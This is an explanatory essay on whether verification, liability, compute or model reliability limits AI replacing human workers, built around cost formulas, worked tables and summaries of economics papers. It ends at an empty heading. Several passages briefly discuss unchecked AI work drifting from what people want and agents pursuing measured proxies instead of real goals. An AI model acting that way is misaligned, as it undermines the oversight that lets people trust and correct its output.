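# Verification and liability costs as a limit on replacing human workers with AI

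## What it costs to replace a worker with AI, and which cost sets the pace

When an AI system takes over a paid task, the employer stops paying a person to do it but has to pay for computing, checking the output, correcting errors, and the consequences of errors that the checkers miss. Verification cost is the cost of finding out whether the AI's work is good enough to use, and most of it is the time of people able to judge the work. Liability cost is the expected cost of legal responsibility for errors, including damages, legal defence, penalties and insurance against them. Computing now costs very little for many office tasks, and some economists and lawyers hold that verification and liability costs determine how fast AI replaces workers. Others think the pace depends on the price of computing at scale, what the models can do, or how slowly organisations rearrange their work.

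### From a draft to a result someone will stand behind

A junior lawyer could write a manager a two-page summary of a fifty-page supply contract, covering how long it runs, how the price can change, who can end it and with how much notice. *Better Call GPT, Comparing Large Language Models Against Lawyers* (2024) put the average cost of a contract review at $74 for a junior lawyer and about 2 cents for the fastest language model. Stronger models cost more to run. *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's page for its leading public model of late 2026, lists prices of $8 per million tokens (word fragments) that the model reads and $40 per million that it writes. At those prices, summarizing a 35,000-token contract costs 48 cents if the model writes 5,000 tokens, including its working.

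The manager gets a draft for 48 cents but can't tell from the draft alone whether its notice period is right. *The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) tested four families of models on six kinds of document work, including summaries of real financial filings. About 96% of the scored elements in those summaries were correct. The confidence that the tools stated for each element was almost useless for finding the errors, scoring 0.52 at separating right from wrong on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Across all six kinds of work, a reviewer had to check all of the output when a tool stated no confidence. When the tool had to cite its sources and state a confidence, the reviewer had to check 49%, and the errors left over stayed within 1% in 17 of 20 configurations.

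How long a person spends checking the AI's work matters a good deal. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) illustrates this with a thought experiment in which two analysts use the same model for a brief that takes ninety minutes by hand. One checks the draft against the source documents, fixes two wrong figures and finishes in thirty-four minutes. The other likes the draft and finishes in six. The second analyst saved more time, but the two wrong figures are still in the brief, and whoever finds them will have to spend time on them too.

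Finally, the lawyer sends the summary out under the firm's name, and the client acts on it. Yuvaraj (2025), in *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI*, points out that lawyers must stand by the accuracy of whatever they produce. As a preview of negligence claims, Yuvaraj cites a consulting case in which Deloitte partly refunded the Australian government for a report with mistakes that allegedly came from AI. According to *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a lawyer with no evidence about where a tool tends to fail must either verify everything or accept significant risk.

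### Tasks, jobs and replacement

Writing the summary is one of many tasks in the junior lawyer's job. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a data scientist who defines a business question, fetches data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents it. AI might do the middle three steps while the data scientist does the first and last and checks the report. That would change the work a lot, but it may or may not eliminate any jobs.

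Substitution here means that AI does a task and the employer pays for less human labour as a result. Assistance means that AI helps a worker who stays. If a lawyer finishes summaries in a third of the time and spends the afternoon on other clients' work, AI has assisted the lawyer. If the firm instead handles the same number of contracts with two juniors where it had four, AI has substituted for labour, even though a lawyer still reads every summary. Demirer and colleagues call a step "augmented" when a person verifies the AI's output and "automated" when nobody does, but an employer can cut staff in either case.

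Several steps separate a capable model from a lost job. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) distinguishes exposure (AI could help with the task), adoption, reassignment of the task, and change in employment. New tasks can also offset the displacement (*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence*, 2025). The cost comparison below applies to reassignment, when an employer decides whether a person or AI does the task.

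### The cost comparison

Substitution pays on a given task when

compute + review + redoing + (error rate × share of errors missed × loss per error) + insurance and compliance **<** the human's cost

Everything on the left, per task, is the full cost of AI work.

Compute cost is the cost of running the model, including failed attempts. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) divides the cost of one attempt by the chance that it succeeds. If a summary costs 48 cents to generate and is correct three times in four, each correct summary costs 64 cents on average. The formula doesn't include the cost of checking which summaries are correct. On a benchmark, that cost is zero because there is an answer key.

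Review costs the time of someone able to judge the output, at that person's rate of pay, and redoing costs whatever it takes to repair or replace what fails. The two are hard to separate. In the model of Demirer and colleagues, a worker prompts, checks and tries again until the output is good, so the expected human time is the time for one round divided by the success rate. If a round takes twenty minutes and succeeds three times in four, the expected time is just under twenty-seven minutes. A better AI model therefore saves reviewing time as well as reducing errors. Review and redoing can cancel most of a headline saving. On OpenAI's GDPval tests of professional tasks, Lijo notes, GPT-5's gain was at most 1.39-fold after an expert reviewed the output and redid the failures.

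The term in brackets is the expected cost of mistakes that nobody catches. The error rate is the share of AI outputs with a mistake that matters, the share missed is the fraction of those that pass every check, and the loss per error is the average cost of a mistake that reaches a client, a patient or the public. If one summary in ten contains a serious mistake, the reviewer misses one in five of those mistakes, and each missed mistake costs $1,000 on average, the expected loss is $20 per summary. The insurance and compliance term covers premiums, record-keeping, audits and anything else the employer must buy to use AI for the task.

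The human side of the comparison must include more than a wage, because people also make mistakes and need supervisors and insurance. Artificial Lawyer's *AI Tools Sometimes Better Than Human Lawyers* (2025) describes a contract-drafting benchmark in which experienced lawyers produced a reliable first draft in 56.7% of tasks, and the best of them in 70%. According to LawNext (2025), one lawyer wrote a 9% penalty clause where the instructions asked for 10%, which every AI tool got right. On another task, only the human lawyer managed to take the parties' full details from a screenshot. Erol and colleagues assume that a qualified expert is nearly always correct, which overstates human reliability. Banerjee and colleagues do better by including the costs of human errors, absenteeism and turnover, which they weigh against AI's reliability, compliance and reputational risks.

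The terms also depend on each other. An employer can cut the review bill by reviewing less, but the share of errors missed then goes up. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) shows that a check is worth paying for when it costs less than the loss per error multiplied by the resulting drop in the error rate. For the summary, review cuts the error rate from 10% to 2% and a mistake costs $1,000, so the firm should pay up to $80 for the review.

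Lijo extends this reasoning by letting the worker choose how long to check. If a mistake takes five minutes on average to find, ten to repair, and six hundred to deal with if it slips through, checking saves time only when the model is wrong more than about 0.85% of the time. Above that threshold, a worwho checks for the optimal time lets mistakes through at the same 0.85% whatever the model's error rate, so improving the model shortens the checking but doesn't reduce the errors in the finished work. The exact result depends on an assumption about how people find errors, and Lijo shows that it holds only roughly under other assumptions. Still, it is a reason not to expect losses from missed errors to fall in proportion to model error rates.

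### Which cost binds

Suppose a task costs $100 in total when a person does it. With AI, it takes $3 of compute, $40 of review, $8 of rework, $20 of expected losses from missed errors, and $4 of insurance and compliance. The total is $75, so replacing the person saves $25. Halving any of these items would save the employer more money but wouldn't change who does the task, because AI already does it.

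To see which cost holds substitution back, one has to look at the tasks that have not moved. Suppose the firm has 500 tasks with these same AI costs, and that the human's cost varies evenly from $50 to $100, ten tasks to the dollar. AI gets the 250 tasks on which a person costs more than $75. Halving one item at a time gives this:

| Item halved | Cost before | New full cost | Further tasks that go to AI |
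|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | $3 | $73.50 | 15 |
| Review | $40 | $55 | 200 |
| Redoing | $8 | $71 | 40 |
| Loss from missed errors | $20 | $65 | 100 |
| Insurance and compliance | $4 | $73 | 20 |

The binding constraint is the cost or shortage that, if eased, would lead to the most additional substitution. In this firm, it is review. Even if compute were free, the firm would shift only 30 more tasks to AI.

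The idea comes from development economics. In *Growth Diagnostics*, Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005) asked which of a poor country's many economic distortions its government should tackle first, and warned against picking the largest. A country may tax foreign borrowing heavily, but abolishing the tax may do almost nothing for growth if the country lacks demand for investment. Similarly, the largest cost of using AI may not be the one that limits how many workers it replaces. Suppose a second firm has two kinds of work, and a person costs $100 for either. On its legal opinions, review alone costs $300. On its image processing, compute costs $30, review $10 and everything else $70. Review is by far the larger cost, but halving it would move no work to AI, because the opinions would still cost more than $150 and the images $105. Halving compute would move all the image processing to AI by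 bringing its cost down to $95, so compute is the binding cost in that firm.

A shortage of qualified reviewers, like the cost of review, can limit how quickly AI replaces workers. If the only three people qualified to check the work are busy until spring, a larger review budget will help little before then.

### The claim and its rivals

The claim examined here is that verification and liability costs are the binding constraint on replacing workers with AI across much of the economy. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) makes the most general version of the claim, that human capacity to verify is the limit on growth. In a Taipei Times commentary (2026), the economist Carl Benedikt Frey argues more narrowly that the bottleneck moves from doing the work to certifying it where mistakes are costly and correctness is hard to observe. *The Verification-Value Paradox* (Yuvaraj,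 2025) suggests that in legal practice, extra checking will often cancel the efficiency gain. That hypothesis holds only if review costs nearly as much as doing the work by hand. The broader claim gains support if, among tasks that models do equally well and equally cheaply, AI replaces workers most where mistakes are quick to spot and cheap to fix. It gains more if a faster way of checking, or a change in who pays for errors, shifts work to AI without a new model.

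The cost of compute is the obvious alternative to verification and liability costs as the main limit on replacing workers. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘The cost of compute is far beyond the costs of the employees’*, reports an Nvidia executive's view that AI currently costs more than paying human workers, in sharp contrast to a summary that costs 48 cents. If compute costs set the pace, employers should replace more workers when the price of an unchanged model falls, even if review stays the same, and return tasks to people when compute bills rise.

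Another explanation is that the models are not good enough yet. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, identify accuracy as the binding constraint because the last few points of accuracy cost disproportionately more than the earlier ones. They conclude that automating part of a task is often cheapest. Ahuja's results lend this some support, despite the paper's title. Of the 25 configurations that passed a demonstration and then failed the stricter test for production use, 22 failed on accuracy, usually along with something else. The case for model ability would be stronger if tasks moved to AI when a better model arrived and the checking rules stayed the same, or if people kept the tasks that models do badly even where a check takes seconds. Better models also cut review time, so the tasks that best separate model ability from checking costs are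 those that models already do well but people still find slow to check.

The last rival explanation is that the need to reorganise work sets the pace. Demirer and colleagues describe a workflow of four steps, two easy for AI and two hard. When the easy and hard steps alternate, the fastest arrangement uses no AI and takes 28 units of time. When the easy steps are side by side, AI can do both in one run, a person checks once at the end, and the total falls to about 24. Only the order of the steps differs between the two cases; the model and the checker are the same. If this explanation is right, there should be many tasks where the cost comparison already favours AI but firms have not adopted it. Firms with the same tools and legal exposure should also differ in how much they use AI, depending on whether they have reorganised.

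### Costly checking without a brake on job losses

So far, the comparison has counted every missed error as a cost to the employer, but employers do not always pay. In the invented $100 task, suppose the $20 of expected loss arises as in the contract summary, from a 10% error rate, one error in five missed, and $1,000 per error. If the firm drops review, it saves the $40 spent on review and the $8 spent on redoing work, since nobody sends anything back. But every error then goes uncaught, and the expected loss rises to $100. This brings the full cost to $107, so the person keeps the task.

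If clients and the public bear three quarters of the losses, AI costs the firm $60 with review and $32 without it. The firm therefore replaces the person and skips the checks, although this costs everyone together $7 more than the person did. Verification is just as expensive as before, but its cost has reduced the value of AI without protecting the job.

Catalini and colleagues expect this kind of unverified deployment to become privately rational, and MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow’s AI economy, what’s the role of humans?* (2026) describes an incentive to meet visible measures such as speed and volume without proper human checks. Law is a partial counterexample because lawyers do check AI-written briefs. According to *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026), they do so because courts and clients have made skipping the check more expensive than doing it.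 High verification costs can therefore protect jobs, but much less so where the employer pays for neither the checks nor the mistakes.

Even an employer who bears the losses may skip checks if they underestimate how often the model is wrong. In Lijo's example, a worker who believes the error rate is a tenth of its true value appears to save about 12 minutes a task, but loses 33.5 minutes once the extra mistakes are counted.

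## An economic model in which human checking is the scarce input

*Some Simple Economics of AGI*, by Catalini and colleagues, gives the fullest statement of the claim that checking is the limit. It models an economy on its way to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do nearly all the work people do. The model shows how two of the costs compared above, running the AI and checking its output, change as computing power grows.

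### Two costs and two thresholds

The model places every task in the economy on a line from 0 to 1, with the easiest to automate first. Having AI do task i costs

c_A(i) = i / K_C

where K_C is computing power multiplied by the knowledge that AI can draw on, public or private. Doubling K_C halves the cost for every task. Checking the result costs

c_H(i) = w × t_fb(i) / S_nm

Here w is the wage, t_fb(i) is the feedback delay (the time between doing the work and learning whether it was right), and S_nm is the checker's experience. The delay is milliseconds for code that fails to compile and years for a venture capital investment. Experience lowers the cost because experienced checkers can often predict how work will turn out.

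A firm gives a task to AI when c_A is below the wage w, and it can afford to check the work when c_H is below B, the most it will pay to verify that task. Suppose the wage is 100, experience is 10 and B is 50. Checking then costs 10 for each unit of delay, so the firm can afford it only for tasks with a delay under 5. If the unit is a month, a sales forecast that proves right or wrong after three months costs 30 to check, and a hiring decision that takes a year to judge costs 120.

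The two thresholds divide all tasks into four zones, by whether they are cheap to automate and whether they are affordable to check. The verifiable share, s_v, is the share of tasks that are both. The measurability gap is the share of tasks that are cheap to automate minus the share that are affordable to check.

### What more compute changes

Suppose that feedback delays are spread evenly from 0 to 10 and are unrelated to how hard a task is to automate. People can then afford to check half of all tasks. The table shows the size of each zone at three levels of K_C, using Catalini and colleagues' names for the zones.

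| | K_C = 0.004 | K_C = 0.008 | K_C = 0.010 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate, affordable to check (safe industrial zone) | 20% | 40% | 50% |
| Cheap to automate, too costly to check (runaway risk zone) | 20% | 40% | 50% |
| Costly to automate, affordable to check (human artisan zone) | 30% | 10% | 0% |
| Costly to automate, too costly to check (pure tacit zone) | 30% | 10% | 0% |
| Measurability gap | −10 points | 30 points | 50 points |

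Doubling compute from the lowest level doubles the work that AI does with a check behind it, raising the verifiable share from 20% to 40%. Doubling the checking budget at that level would have the same effect, because every task would become affordable to check. Once K_C reaches 0.010, AI is cheaper than people at every task. More compute then adds nothing to the verifiable share, but doubling the budget would still raise it from 50% to 100%. The paper's first proposition is that compute can raise the share of tasks that AI does cheaply to 100%, but the verifiable share can't exceed what people can afford to check. The proposition describes an economy where compute is already plentiful, and its ceiling assumes human checkers. The authors consider letting AI do the checking, at a cost that falls with compute, but they expect this to create false confidence because the two systems would tend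 to make the same mistakes.

The gap itself is a poor gauge of risk. It is negative in the first column even though AI does a fifth of all tasks unchecked, because tasks that people could check but AI can't yet do cheaply count against it. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge this, and point to the runaway risk zone as the real exposure. They nevertheless use the gap in their equation for alignment, the degree to which AI does what people want. In their third proposition, alignment settles at

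τ* = T_nm / (T_nm + η × gap)

where T_nm is the share of human time that goes into steering and checking AI, and η is how fast AI's behaviour drifts when people can't check it. With η at 1 and a gap of 0.5, alignment settles at 0.17 if people spend a tenth of their time on oversight and at 0.5 if they spend half. When the gap is negative the equation sets it to zero, so the first column shows no drift at all.

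### Where experienced checkers come from

People learn to check work partly by doing it, and AI is taking over much of the work that beginners do. In the model, experience grows with time spent on work that AI could also do (T_m) and on deliberate practice, for instance in simulations (T_sim), and it fades at rate d. It settles at

S* = (T_m + T_sim) / d

Suppose people spend 40% of their time on such work and 10% on practice, and experience fades at 5% a year. Experience settles at 10, as in the example above. If AI cuts the working time to 15%, experience settles at 5. Checking then costs twice as much, the longest affordable delay drops from 5 to 2.5, and the verifiable share in the last column of the table falls from 50% to 25%. To bring experience back to 10, people would have to raise practice from 10% to 35% of their time.

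Catalini and colleagues call this the "missing junior loop" in their second proposition. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites an earlier version of the worry from Bainbridge, who argued in 1983 that automation leaves people the hardest tasks while eroding, through disuse, the skills those tasks need. At a fading rate of 5% a year, half of the drop from 10 to 5 takes about fourteen years, yet Catalini and colleagues expect AI to transform the global economy within one or two years. On those numbers, the loss of junior jobs explains little about the cost of checking today, though it may well matter for the checkers of the 2040s.

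A second effect, the "codifier's curse", affects existing experts. When a senior lawyer corrects an AI draft, the correction becomes training data, which raises K_C and makes the lawyer's work cheaper to automate. Lawyers as a group might do better to withhold their corrections, but any lawyer who does so loses the fee to someone who will provide them.

One of the paper's extensions is in tension with the missing junior loop. It assumes that an expert's wage rises faster than their experience, to explain why some checking becomes unaffordable. If the wage grows with experience to the power 1.5, an expert with twice the experience costs 2.8 times as much, and checking becomes 41% more expensive. But halving everyone's experience then makes checking 29% cheaper, which is the reverse of the second proposition. The two results are compatible if wages rise because experienced people have become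 scarce, rather than because each of them knows more. The core model can't show this because it takes the wage as given and has no labour market.

### Unchecked work instead of a halt

AI gets a task whenever c_A < w, and the budget B determines only whether anyone checks the result. In the last column of the table, AI therefore does every task, half of them unchecked because the budget doesn't cover checking, so the shortage of checkers saves no jobs. Catalini and colleagues say explicitly that the bottleneck does not stop deployment. In MIT Sloan's article on the paper, Catalini also doubts that limits confining AI to helping workers would survive competitive pressure.

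The paper describes verification as the binding constraint on *growth*, meaning useful output. In its core model, however, compute is the binding constraint on *substitution*, because only more compute (K_C) or a higher wage moves another task from a person to AI.

In Farsight's *The Slopconomy and its Alternatives*, an interview about the paper, Catalini takes a different line. He calls verification "the last mile and the final bottleneck" for many tasks, and says this bottleneck shapes the timeline. That is hard to square with the core model unless firms themselves pay for bad work. Another extension allows for this by having the firm choose its checking budget to minimise

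C(B) + ℓ × (1 − τ) × (1 − s_v) × L_a

The first term is spending on checks. The second is the expected liability cost of unchecked work, where L_a is the amount of AI labour and ℓ is how much of the harm the firm has to pay for. When ℓ is near zero, the firm spends as little on checking as it can. Stricter liability raises ℓ and therefore B, and by the fourth proposition a higher B enlarges the verifiable share. In the running example, raising B from 50 to 80 extends the affordable delay from 5 to 8. The authors therefore expect firms in healthcare, finance and defence to hire expert checkers, and to have them check samples as the volume of AI work grows.

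In this extension, higher liability increases checking, but the amount of AI labour stays fixed. A footnote outlines a fuller version in which the firm also chooses how much AI to use. A high enough liability ℓ should then make some firms keep human workers, although the paper doesn't derive how many.

*Theory Slop*, a hostile blog post, objects that lawyers, doctors and engineers already sign for their work under licences they could lose, so using AI output without checking it would ruin their careers. The post is a weak source, drafted with the help of chatbots, but this point is sound. In the model's terms, licensed work has a high ℓ, so firms should pay to check it.

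As evidence, the paper notes that the first popular AI products were chatbots, image generators and short pieces of code, all of which a person can judge in seconds. This fits the theory, but it fits other explanations equally well, because models could already do these tasks and mistakes usually had minor consequences.

### Assumptions that drive the results

The formula for c_H makes checking more expensive as the feedback delay grows, even if the check itself is quick. Suppose two contract summaries each need an hour of a lawyer's time, but a mistake would surface in a day in one and in five years in the other. The formula makes the second about 1,800 times as expensive to check. Catalini and colleagues defend this by treating the delay as a "duration of liability", in which whoever approves the work is liable until any mistake would surface. But the cost of carrying a risk for five years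 is the chance of a claim multiplied by its size, not five years of wages, and it may be tiny for a routine contract. The formula is more plausible where nobody can judge the work until the results are in, as with a venture capital investment. Reading time is a better measure for a summary that a lawyer can compare with the contract.

The model also gives unchecked AI work no value. Only verified AI labour enters the production equation, and the rest can do harm if alignment is imperfect. Even a perfectly aligned system would therefore produce nothing of value until somebody checked its work. Most people who use AI would find this odd. Most of what AI wrote in Ahuja's financial summaries was correct before anyone checked it, so a reader who skipped the check would take a risk but usually get a correct figure. If the model counted unchecked work at its average value minus expected losses,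 checking would look less like a strict limit on output.

The model also compares the cost of automating a task with the wage, and the cost of checking it with a separate budget. If the wage is 100 and the checking budget is 50, a task that costs 90 to automate and 45 to check passes both tests, so the model puts it in the safe industrial zone. But the firm would spend 135 to replace a person who costs 100. A task that costs 1 to automate and 60 to check fails the second test, although AI with a full check would save the firm 39. The fuller version in the footnote subtracts compute, checking and liability costs from a single profit figure, but the zones and the four propositions don't use that version.

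The model exempts human work from this test and counts each hour of it at full value, with no checking cost and no allowance for mistakes. Yet it takes just as many years to find out whether a human's investment was good as it does for an AI's. If a firm can't afford to verify such decisions when AI makes them, it couldn't afford to verify them when people did. Replacement depends on how much more checking AI needs than a person does, and the model has no term for that.

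The authors estimate none of these quantities from data, so the model doesn't show how large any zone is. Some of the propositions also follow almost directly from the definitions. For example, a bigger checking budget by definition means that more tasks can be checked. Clark, in *Import AI 447*, a newsletter about AI research, called the paper fun but suspected that its economic theory was there more for show than to support the argument. That is a little harsh, because the equations make it easy to see that the ceiling depends on human checkers staying scarce, and that AI gets a task whether or not anyone can check it.

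### A model in which the worker chooses whether to check

*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) presents a model that avoids several of these problems. A worker can do a task by hand, give it to AI, or give it to AI and check the result. In the model, people sometimes fail too, and unchecked AI work has value whenever it is right. The costs of running the AI, checking its work and redoing it are added together. More checking effort catches more errors, with diminishing returns.

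In the paper's illustrative example, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. Success is worth 8 to the worker and 14 to the employer, while failure costs them 6 and 12. Doing the task by hand costs the worker 4 in effort, and running the AI costs nothing. The employer also bears 30% of the worker's effort cost.

| | Chance of success | Worker's payoff | Employer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
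| By hand | 75% | 0.5 | 6.3 |
| AI, no check | 65% | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| AI, with a check by someone good at finding errors | 79% | 3.7 | 8.1 |

For a worker who is bad at finding errors, checking isn't worth the effort, so the worker delegates the task to AI without checking the output. This leaves the worker better off but the employer worse off than before AI arrived. If the worker is good at finding errors, both are better off. Because the worker's payoff is linear in the share of work delegated, the worker delegates everything or nothing, and a small difference in skill can switch the choice from one to the other.

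In this model, work goes unchecked even though the employer bears heavy losses from failure, because the employer doesn't control the checking. Catalini and colleagues' liability remedy wouldn't address this additional cause, since making the firm pay for errors helps only if the firm can get its staff to look for them. But the model concerns a worker who stays in the job, so it doesn't address how many workers the employer keeps.

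### Judgment as the scarce input

*The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) focuses on a different human ability. It models computers and AI as tools that replace skill in carrying out a task, and shows that these tools always make "opportunity judgment" more valuable. This is the ability to notice that a process is worth starting or could be better. For example, a marketing manager who sees that a product would appeal to a new group of buyers gets more out of that insight when AI can produce the campaign in an afternoon. Whether tools also complement other kinds of judgment depends on the tool.

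Catalini and colleagues reply that AI agents will learn to spot opportunities too, so this human advantage will shrink as more of the world becomes measurable. They also argue that managers who can easily tell whether one agent has done good work may not have time to check a hundred at once, however well they understand the work. This second argument is stronger than the first, which rests on a forecast about what AI will be able to do. In the Farsight interview, Catalini calls scope, taste and judgment "mostly cope" as reasons to feel safe from AI, but he exempts frontier research, politics and deciding what is worth doing, which leaves a fair amount of room for judgment.

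The two accounts imply different outcomes if checking suddenly became cheap. Suppose the marketing firm could tell instantly and for free whether a campaign would work. On Catalini and colleagues' account, the manager would no longer have any value as a checker, while on Agrawal and colleagues' account, the firm would still need someone to think of the campaign. If employers kept their staff after a check became quick and reliable, that would therefore be evidence that judgment is the scarce input.

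### Rivals that put the limit elsewhere

Catalini and colleagues test each task separately. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) show that this can miss effects between tasks when their qualities multiply, so that one bad part spoils the whole. Suppose a worker prepares a three-part report and each part has quality 0.8, for a total of 0.51. If a machine takes over one part at the same quality and the worker uses the spare time to raise the other two to 0.9, the total rises to 0.65. Because automating one task changes the value of the others, Gans and Goldfarb find that firms may need to automate several at once or none. Workers' income can also rise, because the tasks they keep become more valuable. If checking is one of those tasks, its rising price may be a sign that workers are gaining from AI, as well as a cost that slows AI's adoption.

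*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which the pace of automation depends on data, which improve AI's performance on the tasks it already does and help it take on new ones. Even in the version where AI eventually does everything, the share of tasks that people do shrinks slowly, as a power law in time. If it halves between year 10 and year 20, the next halving takes until year 40. Human jobs could therefore persist for a long time in such an economy even if human checkers were not scarce.

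Restrepo (2025) studies the long run after AI becomes able to do all economically valuable work. In this model, compute automates everything that growth depends on, wages approach the cost of the computing power that could do the same work, and labour's share of national income falls towards zero. Human checking has no special role. Catalini and colleagues object that this leaves out the problem of delegation, since a very capable agent can still pursue what its makers were able to measure instead of what they wanted.

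*Theory Slop* argues that a system as capable as the one Catalini and colleagues describe should be able to check its own work, which would remove the bottleneck. This doesn't quite follow, because a system's ability to find its own mistakes doesn't give anyone else a reason to trust its report. But if people found a way to trust AI checkers, the cost of checking would fall with the price of compute, and the long run would look much more like the one Restrepo describes. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* says that tools can amplify human oversight, but that nobody has shown that it scales indefinitely.

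## The price of compute against the price of labour

Some of the heaviest users of AI complained about their bills in 2026. In Axios' April article *AI can cost more than human workers now*, Bryan Catanzaro, an executive at the chipmaker Nvidia, said that his team's AI cost more than its workers. Uber's chief technology officer had already spent the company's AI budget for the year.

Compute could also limit the replacement of workers in ways these bills don't show. Agents, models that work through a task in many steps, use far more compute than a model that answers a single question. By the time they can do a person's job, they might cost as much as the person. Even if each task were cheap, there might not be enough chips and electricity for AI to do every task.

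### Expensive tasks or more tasks

A compute bill can be large because each task is expensive or because there are many tasks. Catanzaro runs applied deep learning at Nvidia, and his team presumably uses most of its compute to train and test models. It would need that compute however many people it had, so his comparison is weak evidence of what it costs to replace staff.

Uber used up its AI budget in four months because its staff used coding tools such as Claude Code more than it had planned. It has since capped spending at $1,500 per employee per month (Rogelberg, 2026, *Tokens are getting cheaper, but companies are spending even more on AI*). That comes to $18,000 a year. If an engineer costs $120 an hour, or $240,000 for a 2,000-hour year, the cap is 7.5% of that cost.

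The consultancy Bain puts spending on tokens at only 1% to 2% of the cost of headcount in software engineering, the field where it finds AI use most advanced. The top 5% of users in a company often use more tokens than everyone else combined. Even this small expense can cause trouble, Bain says, because nobody has budgeted for it and it doesn't fit any existing line in the accounts.

Bain found that token prices halved between December 2024 and December 2025, while the number of tokens used grew "by 4.5 times", which Rogelberg gives as 450%. The total bill therefore rose by a factor of 2.25 if that means 4.5 times as many tokens, or 2.75 if it means 5.5 times as many. Bain gives three reasons. Companies move to the newest model instead of keeping the savings on the old one, agents use more tokens per query, and teams find more work for agents to do. The first two push up the cost of each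 task, but Bain finds that this cost has often stayed flat, so much of the extra spending must have paid for more tasks.

Bain also reports that agents already cost more than offshore workers in a few areas. The price of compute could well be the main limit on replacing workers there, although some of the expense may come from using a bigger model than the job needs. AT&T says it cut its costs by 90% by having large models pass tasks to smaller, specialised ones.

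Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, sees the growth in spending as a case of the Jevons paradox, named after an economist who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines led people to burn more coal. His view could support the compute explanation, because if companies buy much more AI when it gets cheaper, the price must have been limiting how much they bought. But the models also improved over the same year, so it's hard to tell how much of the growth came from lower prices.

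Models have less time to change within a single month. According to EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026), the average price fell 39% from October to November while spending rose 8%. But the average is weighted by use, so it also falls when customers switch to cheaper models. A company can also use 79% more tokens without employing fewer people.

### What an hour of agent work costs

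In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, the philosopher Toby Ord looks at the price of the work itself. He uses data from METR, an organisation that tests AI models and estimates their time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR published a chart showing how several models' time horizons grew as it allowed more spending on each task. Ord divides the spending by the time horizon to get an hourly cost.

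For each model, he marks two points on the chart. The "sweet spot" is where the hourly cost is lowest. Beyond it, the returns to spending diminish until the "saturation point", where it takes 10% more money to lengthen the horizon by 1%. At their sweet spots, the 2025 models cost between 40 cents an hour (Grok 4) and $40 an hour (o3), compared with $120 an hour for a human software engineer. The cost is much higher near the limit of what a model can do. GPT-5 costs about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, and o3 costs $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half.

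Models with longer horizons also tend to cost more per hour. Ord considers this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. If so, AI would become affordable for a task only some time after it became able to do it. He warns that the sample is small and that METR estimated the prices of OpenAI's reasoning models from those of an older one, so their true costs may be several times lower.

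A 2026 reanalysis of METR's data reaches the opposite conclusion by using the cost of individual runs. For each model, it takes completed tasks close in length to the model's horizon, estimates the cost of each run from the number of tokens, and divides that by what a person would cost. The ratio is roughly 3% for recent models, with no upward trend. The reanalysis also calculates each model's horizon when the cost of compute is capped at a fixed fraction of the cost of human labour. Even with a cap of 1/32, this horizon has doubled about every three months since 2024, almost as fast as with no cap.

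The results differ mainly because Ord uses the spending limit for each task, while the reanalysis uses the amount actually spent. A model's horizon depends partly on its successes at much longer tasks, so the limit has to be high enough to cover those. For GPT-5, Ord in effect divides the price of a four-hour task by a horizon of 1.6 hours. GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours cost a median of $1.29, whereas Ord's method requires a budget of more than $10 to reach a horizon in that range. A firm pays for the tokens it uses, so the reanalysis is a better guide to its bill.

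The 3% figure excludes failed runs, though, and half of all attempts fail at a model's horizon. Including them raises the cost for some models, such as o1 and o3, but it stays well below the cost of a person.

A bigger difficulty for a firm is knowing which attempts failed. METR can score its tasks automatically, but most offices can't do this with their work. Suppose a task takes an engineer two hours at $120 an hour, for a total of $240. At 3% of the human cost, each AI attempt costs $7.20 in compute. If half the attempts fail, the firm needs two on average, which brings the compute to $14.40. If an engineer needs 20 minutes to check whether each attempt worked, checking both costs $80. Cutting each check to ten minutes would save the firm $40, while free compute would save $14.40.

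### Long tasks and repeated failures

The case for compute is stronger for long tasks, where an agent may need many attempts. In Stakenborg (2026), in *Agent Economics*, an agent's chance of success halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed number of hours, called the half-life. This gives

compute cost per success = cost of one attempt × 2^(task length / half-life)

The base case has a half-life of five hours and a person who costs $150 an hour.

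| Task length | Compute per attempt | Attempts per success | Compute per success | Cost of a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $18 | 1.1 | $20 | $150 |
| 8 hours | $167 | 3.0 | $507 | $1,200 |
| 16 hours | $352 | 9.2 | $3,235 | $2,400 |
| 40 hours | $950 | 256 | $243,000 | $6,000 |

For a 40-hour task, compute costs about forty times as much as the person. Halving the price of compute would still leave a bill of about $122,000. If the half-life rose from five hours to 20, the agent would need only four attempts, which would cost about $3,800. The obstacle is therefore the model's reliability. In February 2026, Stakenborg put the doubling time for horizons at seven months, which would take the half-life to 20 hours in 14 months. At the rate in the reanalysis, it would take six months.

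The formula also treats failures as random. If the agent lacks an ability the task requires, it may fail on all 256 attempts. But a person can often finish a job that the agent got mostly right, which is cheaper than starting again.

Stakenborg, who has since posted an updated version of the model, adds 15% of the human rate for oversight. On a one-hour task this comes to $22.50, slightly more than the cost of the compute. The charge doesn't grow with the number of attempts, although on the 40-hour task somebody would have to find the one good result among 256.

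### Compute costs in other occupations

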